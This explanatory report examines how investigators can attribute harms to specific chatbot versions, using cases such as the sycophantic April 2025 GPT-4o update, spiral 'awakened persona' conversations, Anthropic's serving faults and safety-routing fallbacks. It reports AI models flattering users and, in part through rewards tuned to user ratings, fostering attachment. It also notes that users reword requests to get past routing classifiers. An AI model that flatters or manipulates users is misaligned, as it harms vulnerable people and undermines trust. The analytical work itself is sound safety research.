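Even a perfect comparison of HH with GG would only identify the version at fault. OpenAI explains that it tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably encouraged agreement.

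OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis by staff, who found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the thumbs data alone caused the sycophancy, removing it would be enough. If the combination caused it, removing any one change might help, or OpenAI could keep all three and strengthen the main signal.

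To find out, OpenAI would have to train more versions, each leaving out some of the changes, and measure sycophancy in all of them. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight models, and OpenAI had deployed only two of them. An outside investigator can't do this without the training data and the reward signals.

### A test that favoured the faulty version

Before release, OpenAI had compared the update with the existing model in an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different users at the same time. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good too. OpenAI launched the update, although some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off.

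The test measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all of these, so a more harmful version could score better than a safer one. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, though one would have needed only a small sample. If flattery rose from 5% of responses to 10%, about 430 responses from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

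Exposure is also harder to measure when people use one version more than the other. Suppose each conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an incident under either version, but people hold 15 conversations a month with the new one and 10 with the old one. The new version then has 50% more incidents per user, even though the rate per conversation is the same. If the new model's flattery caused the extra use, dividing by conversations would leave out part of the flattery's effect, so investigators should also calculate incidents per user. This may matter in practice, because a study by OpenAI and MIT found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

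### Spiral conversations and the memory feature

Some reported harms took weeks or months to develop, so a version that was in use for less than a week is unlikely to explain all of them. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes an unusual pattern found by reading hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. ChatGPT adopted a character that claimed to have awakened and talked at length about spirals and recursion. Users then posted manifestos on the character's behalf and shared "seed" prompts that produced similar characters for other people. Lopez considers this distinct from psychosis, which was present in only a minority of the cases.

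Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, a few over the next months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. The April update can't have been the original cause, because it came more than three weeks after the increase began. (Lopez dates the update to 28 April, but that was the day OpenAI began to withdraw it.) Lopez attributes the increase to the GPT-4o update of 27 March instead.

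The main rival explanation is ChatGPT's memory update. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* states that from 10 April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations, as well as the facts it already saved. A character that had seemed to vanish at the end of each chat could now appear to persist. Lopez notes that users thought the feature contributed, but thinks it came too late to explain the sudden increase, unless OpenAI had been testing it widely beforehand. But in a footnote, Lopez blames the memory update for the overlap between spiral conversations and psychosis.

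The dates are not precise enough to settle this. The memory update came only ten days after the start of April, and Lopez places the typical awakening in "early-to-mid April", based on what users reported later. Lopez also gives no weekly counts. Copying makes the dating even harder, because a practice that spreads from user to user can grow unnoticed for weeks before it looks like a sudden burst. The original cause might then be earlier than either suspected cause. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o on 29 January, close to when the first cases appeared.

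OpenAI could test the memory explanation with its own records, because the feature did not reach everyone at once. Willison (2025) noted that the wider memory was at first available only to paying users, and that free users began to get it on 3 June. OpenAI describes their version as lighter. The competing explanations predict different patterns:

| Suspected cause | Paying users | Free users |
|---|---|---|
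| March model update alone | Rise from 27 March | Rise from 27 March |
| Wider memory alone | Rise from 10 April | Smaller rise from 3 June |
| Both together | Rise from 10 April | Smaller rise from 3 June |

The last two rows are identical because everyone already had the March version when the wider memory arrived. To separate them, OpenAI could look at people who used the same memory feature with a different model. It could also compare GPT-4o users who turned the feature off with those who left it on, although people who change their settings may differ in other ways.

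Emotional use of ChatGPT had been growing for almost a year by then. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about the chatbot. Posts about using it for mental health support, or about becoming attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. The researchers calculate that their monitoring method could have detected this rise by October 2024.

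This makes GPT-4o a plausible cause of the growing attachment, but the method favours explanations based on model releases. Dai and colleagues allowed each trend to bend only at the dates of twelve major releases, so a bend with any other cause would appear to come from a nearby release. They also measured each subject's share of posts, and the other shares would have tended to rise as questions about basic use became less common. They do not present the result as a formal causal estimate. Still, anyone who studies spring 2025 has to allow for a trend that was already rising, or they will attribute too much to that season's updates.

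### Counts of harm

The best available count comes from a support group, the Human Line Project, which collected accounts from people who believed a chatbot had harmed their own or someone else's mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusional beliefs, and four reports described a suicide. About 68% involved ChatGPT.

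Only 86 reports included a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that the April update and the wider memory feature both arrived in this period, but chatbot use was also growing. They draw no causal conclusion. Dates grouped by quarter can't separate the effects of the March update, the memory feature and the April update, which all arrived within about a month. The form for relatives and friends included a question about which platform the person had used, but not which model.

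The collection period could also have produced some of the clustering. The form opened on 7 August 2025 and the data end on 2 February 2026. People may be more likely to report recent harm than older harm, and some cases that began in the final months may not have been recognised in time. Both effects would concentrate the dates in the middle of 2025 even if new cases appeared at a constant rate.

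Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people were hospitalised and three died. Such cases can be hard to attribute to one version of the model. One teenager who died in April 2025 had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, and OpenAI updated the model on 27 March.

OpenAI has measured warning signs on a much larger scale. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment. These figures only cover use after the change, so to estimate the model's effect, OpenAI would need to apply the same method to conversations from before August.

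### GPT-4o's removal and return

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o a second time, and more completely than in the April rollback. If GPT-4o was sustaining spiral conversations, its withdrawal should have had a visible effect on them. Lopez did notice the phenomenon subsiding in August, though new cases still appeared. But posts written almost entirely by the AI seem to have peaked in June and July, so the decline may have started before the withdrawal. Lopez also found that about half of the seed prompts tried on GPT-5 still produced the same sort of character. GPT-5 may have been less likely to start such conversations unprompted but still able to continue them.

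The withdrawal was brief for some people. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours after requests from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) recalls that some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In drug safety terms, this was a rechallenge in which the patients chose whether to take the drug again, and those who did were probably among the most attached. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who thought of GPT-4o as a particular individual, including one who called their companion "Rui" and felt that Rui could not exist on another model.

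Self-selection of this kind can create a large difference between two identical models. Suppose 99 million casual users have 1 incident per million and 1 million attached users have 100 per million, whichever model they use. The overall rate is 1.99 per million. Now half of the attached users go back to the old model and everyone else stays on the new one:

| Group | Users | Incidents | Incidents per million users |
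|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the change | 100 million | 199 | 1.99 |
| New model, after some users return | 99.5 million | 149 | 1.50 |
| Old model, after some users return | 0.5 million | 50 | 100 |

The old model looks about 67 times as dangerous as the new one, and the new one seems to have cut the original rate by a quarter, but the models caused neither difference. An investigator can avoid this error by keeping people in the groups they belonged to before August, regardless of what they chose later. Free users give a cleaner comparison because they could not choose to go back.

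By October, OpenAI was automatically switching models when a conversation showed acute distress, even if the user had selected GPT-4o or another model without extended reasoning. The most important responses to a "GPT-4o user" may therefore have come from another model. OpenAI also added other protections that autumn, which could have caused any fall in harm among the returning users. In separate tests that October, a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, which supports the idea that GPT-5 was safer.

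OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its 29 January announcement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The figure understates how many people wanted it, because only paying subscribers could select the model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Investigators could compare each remaining user before and after the retirement, so that lasting differences between people would not affect the result. The result would apply only to that small group.

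Removing a model can also cause distress. People who felt they had lost a friend might have more crises in the following weeks, even if the model had been bad for them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) uses Reddit posts and control series to estimate how users' language changed after disruptions to AI companions. A study of GPT-4o's harms would need to follow people long enough to distinguish a temporary reaction to losing the model from the lasting effect of no longer using it.

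### Reversals in 2026

OpenAI's notes for 2026, including the later ones reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, list many updates and retirements up to November but no return of a deployed model to earlier weights. An unannounced rollback would not appear there. In September, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns before releasing it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), so there was no record of public use for comparison.

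Most of the reversals with dates involve parts of products other than the model, as Anthropic's did in April. Companies have also withdrawn AI features within days of launch (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*). Withdrawing a feature removes the model, the interface and the activity together, so a fall in incidents can't show which of them was responsible.

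A correction to GPT-5.2 Thinking is more useful for finding causes. On 10 January, OpenAI reduced the model's thinking time at the Standard and Light settings, and accidentally reduced it at Extended too. It restored the Extended thinking time on 4 February but left Standard lower. If mistakes rose at both Standard and Extended in January and fell only at Extended in February, the shorter thinking time would be the likely cause, because a fault in the weights should have affected both settings throughout.

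Scheduled retirements avoid one weakness of rollbacks because the company sets the date weeks ahead rather than in response to a sudden peak in complaints. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, existing conversations continued on newer models without users having to choose a replacement. But the people still using GPT-5.1 were a self-selected group, and faults in the newer models could hide the benefit of removing it.

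On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users, subscribers to its Go plan and people who had not signed in, but it did not change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers, who can serve as a comparison group. If flattery causes some of the harm, incidents should have fallen among users who got the update relative to the comparison group, once the analyst excludes subscribers who reached their message limits and were switched to the updated model.

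## Several versions in use at once

A company often has two versions of a model in use on the same day. A news story, a school holiday or a new usage policy then affects users of both, so it can't easily explain a difference between the versions.

In this invented example, a company gives each version 1 million conversations a week. In the second week, a news story about poisoning prompts riskier questions, and incidents double under both versions:

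| Week | Incidents, old model | Incidents, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2, after the news story | 40 | 60 |

The new model has 1.5 times as many incidents as the old one in each week, with an interval from 1.08 to 2.08 for the two weeks combined. If the company had instead replaced the old model between the weeks, incidents would have tripled from 20 to 60, and people might have blamed the new model for the whole rise.

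The comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise alike, which depends on how each user or request ends up with one version or the other.

| Arrangement | What decides which version answers |
|---|---|
| A/B test | Chance |
| Staged release | The company, often by subscription plan or platform |
| Fallback model | An automated check on the content of the conversation |
| Automatic router | Software that estimates what each request needs |
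| Model menu | The user |

### Chance and release plans

An A/B test gives the strongest evidence because, apart from the model version, the groups differ only by chance, and the usual confidence interval already accounts for chance. Randomising people is usually better than randomising single conversations, since habits and saved memories carry over from one conversation to the next. The company also has to measure the right outcome. OpenAI's test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update measured what users liked, so the more harmful version scored better.

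Companies often try a release on a small "canary" group of users first. Such a group can reveal a fault that spoils many answers, but it is too small to reveal a rare harm. In the earlier invented example, a canary group of 1% of the main chatbot's users would have held about 25,000 conversations in eight weeks. At the new model's rate of 36 incidents per million conversations, the group would have had about one incident.

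Users in the two groups can also influence each other. If someone discovers a prompt that defeats the new model's safeguards and posts it online, users of the old model will try it too. The difference in incident rates between the versions may then shrink, even though the new model triggered the whole rise in incidents.

In a staged release, the groups usually differ from the start. In May 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.5 Instant to all ChatGPT users, but at first gave enhanced personalisation only to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Comparing those subscribers with free users would have tested the personalisation rather than the model, because both groups were getting the new model. Paid users could also keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. Comparing those who kept it with those who switched would test the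 change of model, but the users chose which model to use, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

Difference-in-differences can correct for lasting gaps between subscription plans. A company could avoid most of this problem by randomly choosing which accounts get the new version first. This would take little extra work, since the company would have to stagger the release anyway.

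### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In early August 2025, some users reported that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that serves its models. Anthropic reported no harm from the faults, but the case is unusually useful because the company published how many requests the main fault affected on different platforms.

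Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Customers can reach the models through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent many more short requests to these long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

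By then, two other faults had begun:

| Fault | Models | Dates | Bedrock and Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | Affected, but far less often |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August | Not affected |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not affected |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August, with rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | Not affected |

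The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a question in English might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle.

The compiler bug had a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and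 whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Such tests can find some serving faults without anyone judging a model's answers.

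### Differences in dose

The share of misrouted requests worked like the dose of a drug, and it differed enormously between platforms. Anthropic did not publish failure rates, so this table assumes that 2% of correctly routed requests fail and 12% of misrouted ones do:

| Platform and time | Misrouted requests | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | 2.00% |
| Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 2.02% |
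| Anthropic's own service, early August | 0.8% | 2.08% |
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 16% | 3.60% |

If misrouting was the cause, failures should rise in proportion to the dose. Between the last two rows, the dose rises by 15.2 percentage points and the failure rate by 1.52, which matches the assumption that misrouting makes a request 10 percentage points more likely to fail. If Sonnet 4's weights had become worse instead, the failure rate should have risen by a similar amount on all three platforms, because all of them offered Sonnet 4.

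The real evidence is limited but fits the first pattern, since complaints jumped on the day the load-balancing change began to increase exposure to one of the three faults. But the other two faults also left Bedrock and Vertex AI unaffected, so better results there would not show which fault was responsible. Comparing models helps more, because Opus 4.1 had only the corrupted output and Haiku 3.5 had only the compiler bug. Each model's failures can therefore show what one fault did without the others.

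A link between failures and dose can show that the servers were the source of the trouble, but not what was wrong with them. Anthropic blamed infrastructure alone and did not explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly. If those servers had been running slightly different weights, failures would have risen and fallen with the dose in the same way. Even then, the ordinary Sonnet 4 that answered everyone else would not have been at fault.

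### Dilution and sticky routing

Averages hide most of the damage when a fault reaches only some requests. If it affects a share $s$ of them and raises their failure rate by $d$, the overall failure rate rises by

$$\Delta = s \times d$$

An investigator can recover the effect on the affected requests by dividing the average shift by $s$. The average understates the effect about sixfold at a share of 16% (1/0.16 = 6.25) and 125-fold at 0.8%. The assumed effect of 10 percentage points would appear as 1.6 points in the worst hour and 0.08 points in early August, and few tests could distinguish a 0.08-point shift from noise.

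Dilution also greatly increases the number of incidents an investigator needs. Take a fault that triples the incident rate of the requests it reaches. The overall rate ratio is then $1 + 2s$, or 1.32 at a share of 16% and 1.016 at 0.8%. These are the totals needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 95% interval, if the groups or periods have equal exposure:

| Comparison | Total incidents needed |
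|---|---|
| Misrouted requests with correctly routed ones | about 35 |
| All requests before and after, 16% misrouted | about 415 |
| All requests before and after, 0.8% misrouted | about 124,000 |

A log that records which server answered each request is therefore worth far more than extra traffic.

Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, but some had many more than others. If 16% of messages were misrouted independently, most people who sent 100 messages would have about 16 misrouted. With perfectly sticky routing, 16 people in 100 would have all their messages misrouted and the other 84 would have none. The average is the same, but the second pattern helps explain why users' reports were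 so contradictory.

Stickiness reduces the amount of information in a log. If 5,000 sessions contain 20 requests each, and the requests within a session all succeed or fail together, the 100,000 requests carry only as much information as 5,000 independent ones. An analyst who treats all the requests as independent will report confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

Users can also affect how much they are exposed to the faulty version. Someone who abandons a bad conversation and starts another may reach a working server, while a more patient user stays on the faulty one. Patient users may differ in other ways, such as having harder problems, which could bias a comparison. One solution is to group sessions by the server that received the first request, because the user sent that request before seeing any answer.

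### Routers and selection

Anthropic misrouted those requests by accident. Companies also send certain requests to particular models on purpose, which makes each model's raw incident rate misleading.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs, and explicit requests such as asking the model to think hard. OpenAI continuously retrains the router on signals such as how often users switch models. The mix of requests each model receives can therefore change from month to month even if neither model changes.

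OpenAI later began routing for safety as well. On 2 September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described a plan to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that this went further than the original plan. In October, according to *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), OpenAI changed the router so that it would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without extended reasoning.

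A model that receives the most distressed users will probably have more incidents per conversation, even if it handles them better than any other model would. In these invented figures, the careful model is half as dangerous as the standard one for both kinds of conversation:

| Conversations | Model | Number | Incidents | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 9.5 million | 38 | 4 |
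| Ordinary | careful | 0.5 million | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitive | standard | 0.1 million | 20 | 200 |
| Sensitive | careful | 0.9 million | 90 | 100 |
| All | standard | 9.6 million | 58 | 6 |
| All | careful | 1.4 million | 91 | 65 |

Across all conversations, the careful model looks almost 11 times as dangerous. Comparing only conversations with the same topic label corrects this here, but real routers use details that an investigator may not have. Two conversations with the same label can still differ in the way that led the router to send them to different models.

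Routing can also make it harder to measure an improvement in a model. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) that undesired responses in live use had fallen by 65% for severe mental health symptoms and for self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It had updated GPT-5 but had also been rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. For self-harm, OpenAI credited the fall to additional safeguards as well as the improved model, so the 65% fall cannot be due to the model alone.

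Clinicians' ratings give clearer evidence about the model itself. In challenging conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But subtracting these figures from the live ones wouldn't give the effect of routing, because OpenAI measured the live changes against the August version of GPT-5.

Averaging over all messages also dilutes a change that affects only a few of them. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a change confined to those messages would be 10,000 times smaller in the average.

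### When a weaker model takes over

Some companies release a powerful model but send its riskiest requests to a weaker one. Anthropic runs automated classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that blocked requests about offensive hacking may go to Opus 4.8, and blocked requests about biology that could be misused may go to Opus 5. Because Opus 4.8 receives hacking requests that Anthropic considered too risky for Fable, it might have a high rate of hacking incidents for reasons unrelated to its weights.

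The conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If Opus gives a harmful answer ten messages later, Fable's earlier answers may have helped cause it. Anthropic labels each response with the model that gave it, so an investigator can record both the model that began the conversation and the one that gave the harmful answer. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* also describes a field that shows developers which classifier caused a block.

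Willison describes an outcry over a policy under which Fable 5 would give users less effective help with developing advanced language models without telling them. Anthropic apologised and replaced this with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. While the safeguard was hidden, a user who compared Fable 5 with an older model could have mistaken deliberately weakened answers for a flaw in the new model.

OpenAI did something similar with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent traffic that looked like high-risk cyber activity to the less capable GPT-5.2, and request logs showed which model had answered. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic, some of it legitimate. It also planned to check single requests instead of whole accounts. A flagged account's harmless requests could then stay with GPT-5.3-Codex, and only the suspicious ones would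 go to GPT-5.2. As a result, incidents per request on GPT-5.2 could rise even though neither model had changed.

OpenAI uses a different rule in the API for its later cyber models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, users temporarily lose access and get an error message when suspicious activity passes a threshold. The riskiest users then drop out of the data for a while instead of moving to another model, which would make the cyber model look safer than one whose users all stay.

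One remedy is to compare people by the routing rule they were under, regardless of which model answered them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that on 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to a reasoning model for harder questions. OpenAI could compare the change in incidents among all free and Go users with the change among Plus subscribers. The way the router assigned questions to models would not bias the result, because the comparison includes everyone on each plan. But GPT-5.2 Instant also became the default for free and Go users, so the comparison would be fair only if Plus subscribers moved to GPT-5.2 at the same time.

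### Just above and just below a threshold

If the router scores each request and switches models at a fixed cutoff, another remedy is to compare requests that score just above and just below it. These requests should be almost identical except for the model that answers, so a sudden jump in incidents at the cutoff is evidence that the models differ. Statisticians call this method *regression discontinuity*.

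A tutorial from freeCodeCamp applies it to 50,000 simulated queries. A premium model answers when the confidence score is below 0.85, and a cheaper model answers otherwise. The analyst keeps only queries near the cutoff and fits a straight line on each side:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau D_i + \beta(s_i - c) + \gamma D_i(s_i - c) + \varepsilon_i$$

$Y_i$ is 1 if the user completed the task and 0 otherwise, $s_i$ is the score, $c$ is the cutoff of 0.85, and $D_i$ is 1 if the premium model answered. The coefficient $\tau$ is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation.

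In the simulation, the premium model had a true advantage of 6 percentage points. Using the 21,689 queries within 0.10 of the cutoff, the method estimated 5.5 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 8.2. One narrower range and two wider ones gave estimates between 6.1 and 6.4. Comparing all premium queries with all cheap ones worked just as well, giving 6.3, because difficulty affected completion in the simulated data only through the choice of model. The example therefore shows that the calculation works but does not test the method's main advantage, protection against selection.

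The method requires that nobody can move a score across the cutoff. To check this, the tutorial counts queries in narrow bands of scores and looks for a spike. But one of its bands runs from 0.84 to 0.86, so a query someone moved from 0.855 to 0.845 would stay in the same band and go unnoticed. One of the boundaries between bands should be exactly at the cutoff.

Claude's users can easily move their requests across such a line by rewording them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that editing the earlier message often helps people who return to the stronger model after a switch. People who reword a request until it passes may be more determined than those who give up, so an investigator should use only the first wording of each request.

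Users can also turn automatic switching off, so crossing the cutoff makes the weaker model more likely but not certain. If, at the cutoff, incidents fall by 3 per 10,000 requests and the share of requests that the weaker model answers rises by 60 percentage points, then switching prevents an estimated 3/0.6, or 5, incidents per 10,000 requests. This estimate assumes that crossing the cutoff affects incidents only by changing the model. That assumption would fail if the notice about the switch, or the pause that occurs instead when switching is off, discouraged some users from continuing.

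A usage limit is another kind of cutoff. The original GPT-5 system switched users to a smaller model once they reached the limit, so OpenAI could compare the last messages before the switch with the first ones after it. However, people who continue past the limit may be unusual, and a long session may have become riskier even without the switch.

The result applies only near the cutoff. It could show what a fallback does for borderline hacking requests, but the effect on the most dangerous ones might be quite different. Rare harms are again hard to study. If detecting a doubling takes about 74 incidents and only 2% of incidents fall close enough to the cutoff, the company would need about 3,700 incidents in all. It would also need to have saved every score and every change to the cutoff.

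### Combining logs, an experiment and replays

When users choose their own model, a company may have millions of logged conversations that it can't compare fairly across models. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies how to combine such logs with a small experiment that assigns models at random and a simulator that can run a saved request on any model and record the output.

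The experiment shows how good or bad each kind of output turns out to be, and the simulator shows how often each model produces it. For a request $x$ and an output $m$, let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average outcome in the experiment. The main theorem states that the average outcome of using model $a$ for request $x$ is

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\left[r^*(x,M)\right]$$

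This is the average of the experiment's scores, weighted by how often the simulator gets each output from model $a$. Averaging $q(x,a)$ over all requests then gives the model's overall value. The formula doesn't use the logs, which can make the estimate more precise but can't make it valid.

An invented medical example shows how this works. In the experiment, harm follows 2% of answers that give a specific drug dose and 0.1% of answers that refer the user to a doctor. In replays, the old model gives a dose 10% of the time and the new model 30%:

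$$\begin{aligned} q(\text{old}) &= 0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 0.29\% \\ q(\text{new}) &= 0.7 \times 0.1\% + 0.3 \times 2\% = 0.67\% \end{aligned}$$

The new model more than doubles the risk. It might still look safer in the logs if nurses prefer it and check every dose. If harm followed only 0.5% of the doses nurses received, the new model's logged harm rate would be 0.22%.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

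- The experiment assigns models at random.
- The simulator reproduces what each model would do in real use, and its outputs resemble ones that occurred in the experiment.
- The same output, given to the same kind of user, has the same consequences in the logs, the experiment and real use.
- Nothing about the user affects the output except through the recorded request.
- The experiment's requests are typical of the ones the company cares about.

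The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, and random assignment alone would allow a fair comparison of their average outcomes. The practical benefit of the replays is that outcomes observed with one model can help evaluate the others. If several models give the same dangerous dose, the harm that follows from any one of them helps to score that answer for all of them.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of using the data. In one test, the methods had to choose the best of 20 models for summarising news articles, with language models judging the summaries. The researchers simulated the logs and the experiment by resampling stored summaries. They measured *regret*, the gap in quality between the best model for an article and the one a method chose.

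With 2,000 log entries and only 20 experimental results, using the experimental data alone gave an average regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the logs. With 200 experimental results, using the experimental data alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0128. A method that pooled both sources had the best average rank across 48 settings.

Incident investigators usually want to estimate each model's overall value rather than choose the best model for each request, and a different method may work better for that. One method used the logs only to learn a compact description of the summaries, and relied on the experiment for the outcomes. It was the worst of the six methods at choosing models, but it had the smallest error of the four that were compared on estimating overall value.

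A second test used stored attempts by coding agents to fix software bugs. The same compact-description approach did well when the score depended on features such as the size of the change, but badly when the score depended mainly on whether the fix worked. User ratings and other easily collected measures could fail in the same way if they don't correlate with harm.

The method would have difficulty with rare incidents because a small experiment may contain no harm at all. It also can't score a kind of dangerous answer that never came up in the experiment. The fourth assumption may be the hardest to satisfy for a chatbot. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict the theorem to single requests and answers because the user's earlier reactions in a long conversation shape what the model produces next. Replaying only the last message of one of the 2025 spiral conversations would leave out much of what led to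 the harm.

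## Running the same tests on each version

Outsiders can rarely see a company's logs, but anyone with access to a model can send it the same prompts before and after an update. News, publicity and new users can't affect the result, because the prompts stay the same.

### Dating a change

Suppose a team sends the same 500 prompts to a chatbot every Monday and counts the harmful answers:

| Date | Harmful answers out of 500 |
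|---|---|
| 2 March | 20 |
| 9 March | 23 |
| 16 March | 18 |
| 23 March | 46 |
| 30 March | 44 |

Chance alone would rarely move a count of this size by more than about 12 from one week to the next. The jump of 28 therefore suggests that something changed between 16 and 23 March. Daily tests would have narrowed this to a single day. As in the Claude Code case, running the same prompts through the API would help distinguish a change in the model from a change in the product.

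*ChatLog* (2023) used repeated tests in this way to infer when OpenAI had updated ChatGPT. Scores shifted between March and April 2023 and again between June and July, with little change in between. The score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. A score for recognising emotions rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell to 25.10% by September, so comparing only June and September would have missed the change.

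Testers should decide beforehand how large a shift in scores matters. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical medical chatbot that correctly recommends urgent care in 85% of emergencies, then 90% after further training, then 20% after a new prompt tells it to reason step by step. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the drop to 20% counts. That drop came from the new prompt, so even a very large drop in a test score need not come from new weights.

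### Better on average, worse for some

An average can improve while some answers get worse. A *negative flip* is a test item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. These are invented results for a health chatbot:

| Questions | Number | Wrong, old version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine doses | 100 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
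| Everything else | 900 | 190 | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 100 | 140 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, but the error rate for a nurse who asks only about doses rises from 10% to 25%. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance. If the update made no difference, each of the 25 flips on dose questions would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

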